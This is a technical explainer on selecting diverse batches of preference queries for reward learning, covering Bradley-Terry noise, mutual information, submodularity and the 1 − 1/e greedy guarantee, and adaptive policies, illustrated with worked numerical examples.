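# Guarantees and failure modes when selecting diverse batches of preference queries

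## Learning a reward from comparisons and asking them in batches

Preference-based reward learning teaches a machine what people want by asking them to compare behaviours. A person sees two behaviours, such as two clips of a robot or two replies from a chatbot, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which is a function that scores any behaviour. Developers then train the robot or chatbot to produce behaviour that scores well.

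Human answers are the expensive part, so much research addresses which comparisons to ask for. It is often practical to send out many comparisons at once, which means choosing a whole set. The standard advice is to make the set diverse so that people don't repeatedly answer what is effectively the same question. Several methods for building diverse sets have mathematical guarantees borrowed from combinatorial optimisation and the statistics of experimental design. How much those guarantees help a reward model depends on how one models the reward and the person who answers.

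### From comparisons to a reward

Some tasks supply their own reward, such as a win or loss in chess. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most of what people want from a language model has no such built-in reward. Nobody has a formula for helpfulness or for a good summary, so the reward has to come from human data.

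One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that they give them more consistently, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to respond. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. On the simulated robotics tasks, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, but on Atari games neither was consistently better.

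The simplest version of the mathematics describes each behaviour with a list of numbers called features. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses four in its driving simulator: distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading angle and distance to the other car. A linear reward model scores a behaviour with feature vector φ as w·φ, where the reward weights w are unknown and differ from person to person.

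A preference query shows two behaviours, A and B, and asks which is better. The feature difference, ψ = φ(A) − φ(B), matters because the reward of A minus the reward of B is w·ψ. A person who never errs prefers A exactly when w·ψ is positive. Each query defines a plane through the space of possible weights, perpendicular to ψ, and the answer shows which side of the plane w lies on. Two queries with nearly the same ψ define nearly the same plane, however different the clips look.

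The same linear model partly applies to language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe φ as a vector that the network computes from the prompt and the response (4,096 numbers long in LLaMA 7B), with a final layer that turns it into a score. Fitting only that layer is logistic regression on feature differences. But developers usually train the whole network on the comparisons, so φ changes along with w, and results about the linear model strictly apply only when the features stay fixed. Comparisons also reveal only differences in reward, so adding five points to every response's score would not change any answer.

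Real people are inconsistent, and the usual way to allow for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability of preferring A as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

If the two rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to choose either option. The rater chooses the better option 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 98% of the time when they differ by 4. The formula implies that the error rate approaches zero as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic for human raters, so they assumed that one answer in ten is random, whatever the clips show.

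After each answer, we use Bayes' rule to update our beliefs about w. We multiply the probability of each candidate w by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescale the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose there are two features and w is one of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with probability 25%. We ask a query with ψ = (1, 0), and the person prefers the first option. The two candidates with a positive first weight rise to about 37% each, and the other two fall to about 13% each. Beliefs about the second weight do not change, because the second entry of ψ is zero.

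With continuous weights, the posterior has no convenient formula, so Biyik and colleagues represent it with 1,000 random samples and draw new ones after each update. This sampling takes time, which is one reason to ask for comparisons in batches.

### Why ask in batches

A batch is a set of k queries sent out together, before any of them is answered. The obvious reason to use batches is that annotators can work in parallel. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons for the model in 14 weekly batches, or roughly 70,000 per batch. Waiting for each answer before asking the next question would be impractical at that scale.

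The other reason for using batches is computation time. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) described a trade-off between the number of queries and the time each one takes to generate. In the later paper by Biyik and colleagues, generating queries one at a time took 36 seconds per query in the driving simulator and 146 seconds for a simulated swimming robot, while the person waited. Generating them in batches of ten took about 3 seconds per query. Batching explains only part of that gap, because the one-at-a-time method searched a continuous space of trajectories, while the batch methods picked from a finite pool of candidate queries that the researchers had generated beforehand. They acknowledge this bias but argue that the one-at-a-time method would be slow even with a pool, because it would have to resample the posterior after every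 answer.

With large neural networks, the bottleneck is retraining. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* that retraining the reward model and the language model more often during data collection gives better results but soon takes too much compute. Their periodic baseline retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, while their own method adjusts both models slightly after each batch of 64 prompts. The minimum batch size therefore depends partly on engineering, and updates that need less compute allow smaller batches.

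The tenth query in a batch can't be chosen using the first nine answers, so a well-chosen batch is, on average, no more informative per question than queries chosen well one at a time. The practical aim is to lose as little information as possible, mainly by not asking the same thing twice. Production systems already do some of this by hand. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which trains Meta's social chat characters with Bradley-Terry reward models, drops prompts that lie close together in an embedding space and limits each character to 3% of conversations. These steps increase diversity without estimating how informative each answer would be.

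### Measuring what a batch can teach

Mutual information supplies such an estimate. It starts from entropy, H, which measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin flip has 1 bit, four equally likely possibilities have 2. The mutual information between the weights w and an answer y is the expected fall in entropy from seeing the answer:

I(w; y) = H(w) − E[H(w | y)].

Entropies over weights are hard to compute. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned the expression round so that it needs only entropies over answers:

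I(w; y) = H(y) − E[H(y | w)].

A good query makes the first term large and the second small. The first term is large when we cannot predict the answer, and the second is small when the person would have little doubt about it, whatever their weights. The mutual information of a query with two options is at most 1 bit. A query between two identical clips maximizes both terms, so its mutual information is zero.

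The value of a batch is I(w; y₁, …, y_k), the expected fall in uncertainty about w once all k answers are known. This differs from the sum of the k queries' separate values, and that difference is the reason to choose diverse queries.

If the person never errs, then for the earlier four equally likely candidates for w, a query on the first feature reveals the sign of the first weight and is worth 1 bit. A second query on the same feature would also be worth 1 bit if asked alone, but the two together are still worth only 1 bit because the second answer is certain to repeat the first. One query on each feature gives 2 bits and identifies w. The table also gives these values under Bradley-Terry noise, for queries that change one feature by 4 or by 1.

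| Answers | One query | Two on the first feature | One on each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Right 98% of the time (difference of 4) | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.74 |
| Right 73% of the time (difference of 1) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Repeating a question loses much of the value of a diverse pair when answers are reliable, but little when they are unreliable. In the bottom row, the repeated question keeps 90% of that value because a second answer helps when the first is unreliable.

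Top-k selection scores each query by itself and takes the k best, so it double-counts information that queries share. Suppose a pool holds two queries with ψ = (4, 0) and one with ψ = (0, 3). Individually, they provide 0.87, 0.87 and 0.72 bits. Top-2 selection takes the duplicates and gets 0.96 bits, although pairing either of them with the third query would give 1.59. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) produced the same failure in *BatchBALD* with images of handwritten digits. They put three slightly noisy copies of every image into the pool and acquired labels ten at a time, and top-k selection did worse than picking at random. The same double counting occurs with preference queries, but the effect may differ in size because their task was classification and few preference pools hold so many near-copies.

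### Why nobody finds the best batch

Even with a measure of what a whole batch is worth, trying every batch to find the best one is impractical. Biyik and colleagues note that there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 queries out of 200. Searching them all at a million batches a second would take about 700 years, and the 200 queries are already a shortlist from a pool of 500,000. Evaluating a single batch is also nontrivial, because ten queries have 1,024 possible patterns of answers.

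Practical algorithms therefore look for a good batch rather than the best one. Sequential greedy selection starts with the best single query, then repeatedly adds the query that contributes most to the batch so far. Choosing 10 queries from 200 this way takes 1,955 evaluations. Biyik and colleagues use "greedy" for a different method, top-k selection, which scores each query without considering the rest of the batch. Their preferred method scores batches with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that gives higher probability to sets of dissimilar items.

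The value of the best batch in a realistic pool is unknown, so we can't directly measure how far a given batch falls short of it. We can still limit the shortfall with an approximation ratio, which is the share of the best possible value that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach, whatever the pool. Kirsch and colleagues give a ratio of 1 − 1/e, about 63%, for sequential greedy selection with mutual information. This ratio depends on submodularity, or diminishing returns.

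Whether the 63% guarantee rules out asking the same question twice depends on how noisy the answers are. With error-free answers, a batch that repeats a question reaches 50% of the best value, so the guarantee rules it out. In the noisiest row of the table, such a batch reaches 90%, so the guarantee allows it.

### Three questions that are easy to merge

An approximation ratio bounds how far an algorithm can fall short of the maximum of its objective. It doesn't show that the objective is worth maximising. For example, the number of different background colours in a batch of clips is a poor objective, but it also has diminishing returns, so sequential greedy selection would still reach at least 63% of its maximum.

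When the objective is mutual information, a high value means by definition that the answers will teach us about w, provided that the posterior and the model of the person are right. If they are wrong, the computed value differs from the information we actually get. For example, the query worth 0.87 bits in the table is worth only 0.65 bits if the person answers at random one time in ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Some other objectives fail more badly. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal, a popular objective in robotics, takes its highest possible value on a query that shows the same trajectory twice, so an algorithm could maximise it and learn nothing.

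Choosing queries for their information does not always improve the reward model where people will use it. Houlsby and colleagues acknowledged that most learners ultimately want good test performance, and that information criteria ignore the task and the test data. They saw this partly as a strength, because the eventual use is often unknown in advance. But ignoring it can favour the less useful batch. Suppose that the robot will only ever choose between behaviours that differ in the first feature, and that answers are right 73% of the time. The diverse pair of queries provides more information in total, 0.32 bits against 0.29 for the repeated question. However, only 0.16 bits from the diverse pair concern the first feature's weight, compared with all 0.29 bits from the repeated question.

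Even information about the right weight doesn't always change a decision. After one such answer, our best guess at the sign of the first weight is right 73% of the time. After two, it is still right 73% of the time. If the answers agree, we make the same guess as before, and if they disagree, they cancel out and we have to guess at random.

Only experiments can show how often this matters in practice. In an early one, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. On some tasks, this did worse than choosing pairs at random. They called their rule a crude approximation, so the result is stronger evidence against using disagreement to approximate information than against using mutual information itself. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random choice on modern language models at equal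 labelling budgets. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, so its results measure the trained model's behaviour and are only indirect evidence about reward models.

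## What submodularity guarantees for a greedily built batch

The 63% guarantee for sequential greedy selection holds for any batch-scoring function f with two properties. Here f(S) is the value of a batch S, the empty batch has value 0, and the gain from adding query x to S is f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S).

- f is monotone if no gain is ever negative.
- f is submodular if adding x to a batch gains at least as much as adding x to any larger batch that contains the first one.

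Mutual information behaved this way in the earlier examples. When answers are right 98% of the time, a query on the first feature adds 0.87 bits to an empty batch and 0.09 bits to a batch that already holds a copy of it. If the batch holds a query on the second feature instead, the gain stays at 0.87 bits. This is consistent with submodularity, which requires only that gains never rise as the batch grows.

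### Where the 63% comes from

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the bound in 1978 with a short argument. Let S* be the best batch of k queries in the pool, and let S be the greedy batch at some step.

1. Adding all of S* to S gives a batch worth at least f(S*), because f is monotone. The queries of S* therefore add at least f(S*) − f(S) between them.
2. Add them one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more at its turn than it would have added to S directly.
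3. So the k gains on top of S sum to at least f(S*) − f(S), and the largest of them is at least 1/k of that gap.
4. The greedy step takes the query with the largest gain in the whole pool, so it closes at least 1/k of the gap.

The gap starts at f(S*), and each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of it. After k steps,

f(greedy batch) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)^k] · f(S*).

A greedily built batch of two queries is guaranteed at least 75% of the value of the best batch of two. The guarantee falls to 65% for batches of ten and approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as batches grow. Choosing more queries greedily raises the guarantee relative to a smaller best batch, so 20 greedily chosen queries have at least about 88% of the value of the best 10.

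Greedy selection often does much better than the theorem guarantees. Suppose there are two features, w is equally likely to point in any direction, and answers are free of error. The pool holds ψ = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each query alone gives 1 bit of information, so the algorithm may start with any of them. If it starts with (1, 1), either remaining query gives some of the same information, and the pair gives 1.81 bits in total. The best pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives 2 bits. Starting with (1, 1) therefore gives 9% less information than the best pair, while the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 25%.

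One can also check how close a particular batch comes to the best value without knowing S*. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) describes an upper bound that follows from steps 1 and 2. For any batch A, the best batch is worth at most f(A) plus the k largest gains from adding single queries to A. If A is empty, the bound is the sum of the k highest individual scores. In the earlier pool with two copies of ψ = (4, 0) and one query with ψ = (0, 3), that sum is 1.74 bits. The greedy pair is worth 1.59 bits, so it must reach at least 91% of the best value, and it is in fact the best pair. This check takes very little computation and is more informative about a particular batch than the general 63% guarantee.

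### Top-k selection under the name of greedy

What Bıyık and Sadigh call "greedy selection" is top-k selection, so the 1978 bound does not apply to it. Step 4 requires the gain from adding each query to the current batch, but top-k selection uses only the queries' separate scores.

Top-k selection has a much weaker guarantee. Its batch contains the best single query, which by submodularity is worth at least 1/k as much as the best batch. For ten queries this is 10%, and top-k selection can do as badly as that even with a simple pool. Suppose there are ten features whose weights are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and answers are free of error. The pool holds ten copies of a query on the first feature and one query on each of the other nine. Each query scores 1 bit on its own, so top-10 selection may choose the ten copies, which together yield only 1 bit. Sequential greedy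 selection chooses one query per feature, which yields all 10 bits.

Bıyık and Sadigh prove a convergence theorem that compares the volume their method removes with the volume removed by the best strategy for choosing each question after seeing the earlier answers. The proof counts only the best query in each batch and assumes that the others contribute nothing. With batches of ten, the theorem therefore guarantees 63% of what the best strategy achieves only if the method asks ten times as many questions.

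### Why mutual information qualifies

To apply the bound to mutual information, we need to show that mutual information is monotone and submodular. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, proved that it is both when the observations are independent given the quantity of interest. They studied sensor placement, but the proof carries over directly to preference queries.

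For preference queries, the condition says that once we know w, one answer tells us nothing more about another. The Bradley-Terry model has this property if each answer's error is a fresh random draw. The uncertainty left in the answers once w is known is then a plain sum over the queries:

I(w; y₁, …, y_k) = H(y₁, …, y_k) − [H(y₁ | w) + … + H(y_k | w)].

Adding a query x to a batch S therefore gains

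H(y_x | answers to S) − H(y_x | w).

The second term, H(y_x | w), is the noise in the new answer and does not depend on the batch. The first term is how unpredictable the new answer remains once we have the others. Learning more answers cannot raise it on average, so the gain from adding a given query never increases as the batch grows, which makes the function submodular. The gain is also never negative, because learning w as well as the earlier answers would only lower the first term to H(y_x | w), so the function is monotone.

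In the 98% case, H(y_x | w) is 0.13 bits. With an empty batch, both answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit and the gain is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 bits. After one answer to an identical query, the entropy falls to 0.22 bits and the gain to 0.22 − 0.13 = 0.09 bits.

Without the noise term, the objective would be the joint entropy of the answers, which is also monotone and submodular. Krause and Guestrin compared the two objectives on traffic data from 77 detector stations around San Francisco. Stations chosen greedily for entropy provided slightly less information about the traffic than stations chosen at random, even though the 63% guarantee also held for entropy. Maximizing entropy favors noisy sensors, just as it would favor questions that people answer by guessing.

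Krause and Guestrin also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction greater than 1 − 1/e of the maximum mutual information, even with independent observations. Their hard cases use observations that each reveal many hidden bits. A preference answer carries at most one bit, so the proof does not rule out an algorithm with a better guarantee for preference queries.

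### An annotator who reads the scale backwards

Real annotators also make errors that affect many answers together. Suppose we want to learn the sign of a single weight, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The annotator judges clips perfectly but has a 50% chance of having read the answer scale backwards, which would reverse every answer. The main question shows two clips that differ in that weight's feature. The control question shows a robot finishing its task and a robot falling over, so everyone prefers the first clip.

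The main answer alone gives no information about w, since "A is better" is equally likely whichever sign w has. Nor does the control answer alone, since it shows only whether the annotator reversed the scale. Together they determine the sign of w. Krause and Guestrin used the same structure, the exclusive-or of two coin flips, to show that mutual information is not submodular in general.

We now add two more questions about the same weight, both for a second annotator who reads the scale correctly but picks the better clip only 60% of the time.

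| Batch | Bits about w |
|---|---|
| Main question | 0 |
| Control question | 0 |
| One question to the unreliable annotator | 0.03 |
| Both questions to the unreliable annotator | 0.06 |
| Main and control questions | 1 |

Sequential greedy selection picks the unreliable annotator first, because a gain of 0.03 is greater than zero. At the second step, the main and control questions each still add nothing on their own, so it picks the other weak question. The resulting batch has 6% of the best value, whereas the theorem would guarantee 75% if it applied. Making the second annotator less reliable can bring this share arbitrarily close to zero.

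A 50% chance of reversal is extreme. At 5%, the main question alone provides 0.71 bits, and greedy selection would take it first. Returns can still increase without a control question. If this annotator is asked about two different features, the first answer provides 0.71 bits and the second provides a full bit, because one possible reversal accounts for all the error in both. Greedy selection handles this case because it would choose both questions anyway. The dangerous cases are those in which every useful question appears to add nothing unless it is paired with another.

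Some kinds of noise preserve the premise that answers are independent given w. Christiano and colleagues assume that one answer in ten is random, which keeps the answers independent as long as each lapse is a separate event. Answers become dependent if an annotator misreads an instruction, or if some annotators habitually choose the clip on the left and we don't know which ones do.

One fix is to treat the annotator's reading of the scale as a second unknown and maximise information about both. The answers are independent given both unknowns, so the guarantee holds again, and in the example greedy selection now picks the main and control questions. But the objective also counts information about annotators that is no use for learning w. With ten new annotators, ten control questions would score 10 bits but provide no information about w.

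How much greedy selection suffers in realistic cases has to be measured, and the evidence from sensors is mildly reassuring. Krause and Guestrin fitted a temperature model with direct links between neighbouring sensors, which violates the independence condition. The greedily chosen sensors still predicted slightly better with this model than with the simpler one. In the traffic data, a linked model led to locations very similar to those from the simpler model.

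### The pool sets the standard

The 63% guarantee is relative to the best batch in the pool that the algorithm searches. Biyik and colleagues choose each batch from a shortlist of the 200 queries with the highest individual scores. Suppose the full pool holds 200 copies of ψ = (4, 0), worth 0.87 bits each, and 200 copies of ψ = (0, 3), worth 0.72 bits each. The shortlist keeps only the first kind. Its best pair is worth 0.96 bits, against 1.59 in the full pool, and no method of choosing from the shortlist can recover the difference. With ten features and error-free answers, a shortlist of copies could yield only 1 bit out of a possible 10.

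Randomly generated trajectories vary more than this, so a real shortlist will usually be less uniform. The risk is greatest when earlier answers have determined most of the weights but left one direction uncertain. The highest-scoring queries will then all test that direction, and the shortlist will leave out queries that would have been useful as the second and third picks.

Searching the full pool need not take much computation. The shortlist already requires a score for every query, and Golovin and Krause describe how to reuse such scores through lazy evaluation. Because gains only shrink as the batch grows, an old gain is an upper limit on the current one. The algorithm sorts the queries by their last known gain and recomputes only the one at the top. If its new gain still beats every other query's old gain, it joins the batch. In the example, the second step would recompute the gains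 of the 199 remaining copies, each of which would fall to 0.09, before reaching a query with ψ = (0, 3). The final batch is the same as the one from a full greedy search. Golovin and Krause measured speedups of roughly 4 to 40 times on two sensor problems, using a version that also takes earlier observations into account. The shortcut relies on submodularity, so it could miss the main question in the backwards-scale example.

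The full pool is itself a random sample from a continuous space of trajectories, and Bıyık and Sadigh's theorem explicitly ignores the resulting error. If no trajectory in the pool passes close to another car, the batch can't test preferences about close passing, and no guarantee about the pool will reveal this gap.

### Computing what the answers are worth together

Greedy selection also requires computing the joint mutual information of each batch it considers. The noise terms are easy to compute because there is one per query. The joint entropy H(y₁, …, y_k) is harder because it depends on the probability of every pattern of answers, and k two-option queries have 2^k patterns.

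In BatchBALD, Kirsch and colleagues compute each pattern's probability by averaging over samples from the posterior. For one sampled w, the probability of a pattern is the product of the probabilities of its individual answers. They store these products for the queries already in the batch, so trying a new candidate takes only one more multiplication per pattern and sample. Each of their digit images has ten possible labels, so four images give 10,000 patterns. After roughly the first four images, they switch to 10,000 randomly drawn patterns.

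Preference queries are easier to enumerate, because 13 of them have only 8,192 possible answer patterns. For a batch of ten with 1,000 posterior samples, the last step takes about a million multiplications per candidate, which is manageable for a shortlist of 200. A batch of 50 has about 10¹⁵ patterns, which is too many to enumerate.

Methods for larger batches approximate the sum. For small batches, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, keep a fixed number of sampled answer patterns and extend each one as the batch grows, but they switch to clustering for large batches. Their objective differs from mutual information in that it rewards questions that separate groups of models with different predictions. Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov (2023), in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning*,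 approximate BatchBALD's own objective and save the most time on large batches.

Using a finite set of posterior samples imposes a further limit. A set of answers can at most identify one of the M samples, so the estimated information cannot exceed log₂ M bits. With the 1,000 samples that Biyik and colleagues use, a batch truly worth 20 bits would be estimated at no more than 9.97. Once the estimate reaches the limit, every remaining query appears to add nothing, and the algorithm chooses among them arbitrarily.

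The estimate starts to fall short before that. Ten error-free questions that together provide 10 bits split the weights into 1,024 equally likely regions. With 1,000 random samples, many regions will be empty while others hold two or three, so the estimate averages about 9.2 bits.

This matters little in the driving simulator, which has only four features. Ten planes through the origin divide a four-dimensional space into at most 260 regions, so even perfect answers to ten questions carry at most 8 bits. It would take sixteen questions to reach the ceiling, and more if the answers are noisy. With large batches and high-dimensional reward models, 1,000 samples become too few.

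A related limit applies to estimating mutual information from data alone. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that no method valid for every distribution can use N samples to certify, with high confidence, a value above the order of ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates this as a requirement that the number of samples grow exponentially with the information. Preference learning doesn't depend on data alone, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each answer for any given w. The ceiling of log₂ M comes from replacing the posterior with M sampled points, and raising it by one bit requires doubling M.

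### Greedy selection with approximate gains

How much of the 63% guarantee remains depends on the form of such errors. In the mildest case, the algorithm finds a good query at each step but not always the best one, as happens when it searches a continuous space of trajectories. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, proved that if each chosen query provides at least a fraction q of the largest available gain, the batch reaches at least 1 − e^(−q) of the best possible value. Queries with 80% of the largest gain therefore guarantee 55% of that value, and queries with 50% guarantee 39%.

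Errors of a given size weaken the guarantee more when the gains are small. Krause and Guestrin show that if every estimated gain is within ε of the truth, a greedy batch of k queries loses at most a further 2kε. For example, if ten queries cover ten different features and the answers are right 73% of the time, the best batch is worth 1.60 bits. With exact gains, the theorem guarantees 1.04 bits. With errors of up to 0.05 bits per gain, the batch could lose a further 1 bit, which leaves a guarantee of only 0.04 bits.

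Krause and Guestrin's formula calls for about 2,600 sampled answer patterns per estimate to keep all the estimates within 0.05 bits, with 99% confidence, when choosing ten queries from a shortlist of 200. Reducing the error to 0.005 bits takes a hundred times as many. In their temperature experiment, however, using more samples did not significantly improve the results, so they considered the formula a very loose upper bound on the number needed.

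*Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (Horel and Singer, 2024) considers the case where the value of each whole batch is off by some percentage. Greedy selection keeps nearly all of its guarantee if the error is well below 1/k, where k is the batch size, so a batch of ten needs an error well below 10%. The tolerance shrinks with batch size because each query's gain is a small difference between two larger totals. If a batch is worth 5 bits, a 2% error is 0.1 bits, which can exceed the difference between a good tenth query and a poor one.

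They also prove that, for a pool of n queries, no algorithm can guarantee any constant share without exponentially many evaluations once the error exceeds about 1/√n. That threshold is 0.14% for a pool of 500,000. The hard cases in the proof need batches of at least n^(3/4) queries, or about 19,000 from such a pool, so the result is no reason to distrust a batch of ten.

Random errors can also defeat plain greedy selection, which tends to pick the batch whose error inflates its score the most. In *A Unified Approach to Submodular Maximization Under Noise*, Bhawalkar, Cai and colleagues (2025) study errors that are independent across batches but stay the same whenever a given batch is re-evaluated. Under such errors, greedy selection's guaranteed share falls towards zero as problems grow. They restore the 1 − 1/e guarantee by scoring each batch with the average noisy value of many slightly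 enlarged versions of it, so that the errors cancel. If re-evaluating a batch gives a new error each time, averaging repeated evaluations of that batch is enough. For worst-case errors of any fixed percentage, *Submodular Optimization under Noise* (2016) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a share much above 1/√n with a feasible number of evaluations.

Preference learning can avoid most of this by drawing M posterior samples once and using them to score every candidate batch. If the algorithm also sums over all answer patterns, the estimate is exactly the mutual information for a posterior made up of those M samples. The answers are still independent given w, so the estimate is itself monotone and submodular, and greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the estimate's maximum. Horel and Singer point out that modest errors cause only a modest loss when the approximation stays submodular.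 If the estimates for whole batches of ten are within 0.05 bits of the truth, the guarantee drops by at most 0.08 bits. Biyik and colleagues draw one set of samples per batch. Kirsch and colleagues keep their sampled networks fixed while scoring, because otherwise the estimate would miss the overlap between queries.

Reusing samples does not help if they represent the posterior badly. Zhang and colleagues sampled neural networks for classifying digits and found that the samples clustered around middling models and included few of the most accurate ones. Questions that best separate the sampled models may then do little to find a good one. The same could happen with a reward model whose approximate posterior misses people's actual weights. Greedy selection would still reach at least 63% of the best batch's value, as computed from that posterior.

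## What is guaranteed when later questions depend on earlier answers

The 63% guarantee for a greedy batch is relative to the best fixed set of queries, but few projects ask all their questions at once. A robot learning from one person can update its posterior after every answer, and a company that collects comparisons in weekly batches can use each week's answers to choose the next week's questions. Both follow an adaptive policy, which is a rule for choosing the next query based on the answers so far. The best adaptive policy can do far better than the best fixed set, so guaranteeing 63% of that policy's value is a much stronger result and requires a stronger assumption.

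### Diminishing returns after every possible answer

Golovin and Krause supplied that premise. Δ(x | history) denotes the expected gain from asking query x, given the queries asked so far and their answers.

- An objective is adaptive monotone if Δ(x | history) is never negative.
- An objective is adaptive submodular if Δ(x | history) never rises as the history grows, whatever the new answers turn out to be.

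Ordinary submodularity only limits the gain averaged over the possible answers. An example adapted from Golovin and Krause shows that this is weaker than adaptive submodularity. Suppose an annotator either answers every question or skips every question, with equal probability, and the value of a batch is the number of answers it brings in. The first question adds half an answer on average, but once the annotator has answered it, every further question adds a whole one. The value is a count with no interaction between questions, yet it is not adaptive submodular, because seeing one answer raises the expected gain from the other questions.

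If an objective has both properties, the adaptive greedy policy, which always asks the query with the largest Δ, achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best policy with the same number of questions. If the greedy policy asks ℓ questions and the best policy asks k, the fraction is at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/k). The proof follows the 1978 argument for sets but replaces fixed gains with expected gains given the answers so far.

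The guarantee also allows for some error in the prior. If the learner's prior probability for every possible set of answers is between half and twice the true probability, the greedy policy still achieves at least 22% of the best value.

### Ruling out candidates when answers are error-free

The standard objective that meets these conditions is the total probability of the candidates for w that the answers have ruled out. It assumes that the list of candidates is finite and that the person never errs, so each answer rules out every candidate that predicted the opposite.

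Take a query, and let a be the total prior probability of the remaining candidates that predict "A is better", and b that of the candidates that predict "B is better". The person prefers A with probability a/(a + b), which eliminates b, and prefers B with probability b/(a + b), which eliminates a. The expected gain is therefore

Δ = 2ab / (a + b).

Further answers can only remove candidates, so a and b can only shrink. The formula is the harmonic mean of a and b, which falls whenever either of them falls. The gain from a given query therefore never rises, whatever the answers, and the objective is adaptive submodular. (Volume removal, the robotics objective mentioned earlier, extends this idea to noisy answers.)

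The greedy policy for this objective is generalised binary search, which chooses the query that splits the remaining probability most evenly. Suppose a passenger cares about speed and smoothness, and we only need to learn how much smoothness they would give up for a unit of speed. This exchange rate has 1,024 equally likely values. A query with ψ = (1, −t) reveals whether the rate is above or below t, and the pool has one such query for each of the 1,023 gaps between neighbouring values. Generalised binary search halves the remaining candidates with each query, so it finds the rate in ten queries.

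The 63% guarantee is of almost no use here. Ten well-chosen questions rule out 99.9% of the probability, so the theorem guarantees that ten greedy questions rule out about 63%, which is less than the 75% ruled out by two even splits. The last few halvings add little to this objective, although each provides a full bit of information.

### Bounds on the number of questions

A more useful guarantee limits how many questions the greedy policy needs to identify the right candidate. Golovin and Krause prove that generalised binary search needs at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times as many questions on average as the best policy, where p is the smallest prior probability of any candidate. They originally claimed the same bound without the square, but in 2017 Nan and Saligrama found an error in the proof. The corrected version also needs stronger conditions, which hold when error-free answers eliminate candidates.

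Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, proved a bound without the square or the stronger conditions. If the best policy needs c questions on average, the greedy policy needs at most (c + 1)·ln(nQ/η) + 1, where n is the size of the pool, Q is the value of a complete identification, and η is the smallest amount by which an incomplete identification can fall short of Q. They also show that an adaptive submodular objective can stop being adaptive submodular when it is capped, contrary to Golovin and Krause's claim. A learner who only wants to rule out 95% of the probability therefore can't simply cap the objective at that level and keep the guarantee.

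For the exchange rates, Golovin and Krause's bound is about 629 questions and Esfandiari and colleagues' is about 153. The true number is ten. Both bounds are loose because they have to cover pools that contain no good questions. Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, use a condition on the pool instead. They assume that until the search ends, there is always a question whose "A" answer has a probability within δ of one half. The greedy policy then needs on average at most

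H / h(½ + δ)

questions, where H is the initial uncertainty in bits and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The exchange rates always allow an even split, so δ = 0 and the bound is exactly ten. If the best available split were sometimes only 70/30, the bound would be 11.3.

This condition is easy to check while asking questions, because the learner already computes the probability of each answer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that δ = 0.22 was enough on a dataset of bird species and δ = 0.17 on one of animal attributes. They note that without such a condition, the greedy policy can need at least N/16 times as many questions as the best policy, where N is the number of candidates, as in problems Loveland constructed in 1985. For 1,024 candidates, that is 64 times as many.

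### Mutual information after a surprising answer

Mutual information allows for wrong answers and is submodular over sets, but it is not adaptive submodular.

Suppose only the sign of one weight is unknown, and we are 90% sure it is positive. Each question on this feature gets the correct answer 90% of the time, which under the Bradley-Terry model corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. Errors on different questions are independent.

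| Situation | Probability | Belief that the weight is positive | Value of the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | | 90% | 0.211 bits |
| After the expected answer | 82% | 98.8% | 0.030 bits |
| After the surprising answer | 18% | 50% | 0.531 bits |

Averaged over the two possible answers to the first question, the second question is worth 0.120 bits, less than the 0.211 bits of the first. A batch of two questions therefore has diminishing returns, as set submodularity requires. But after the surprising answer, the second question is worth two and a half times as much as the first was, because that answer raises our uncertainty about the sign from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, leaving more to learn.

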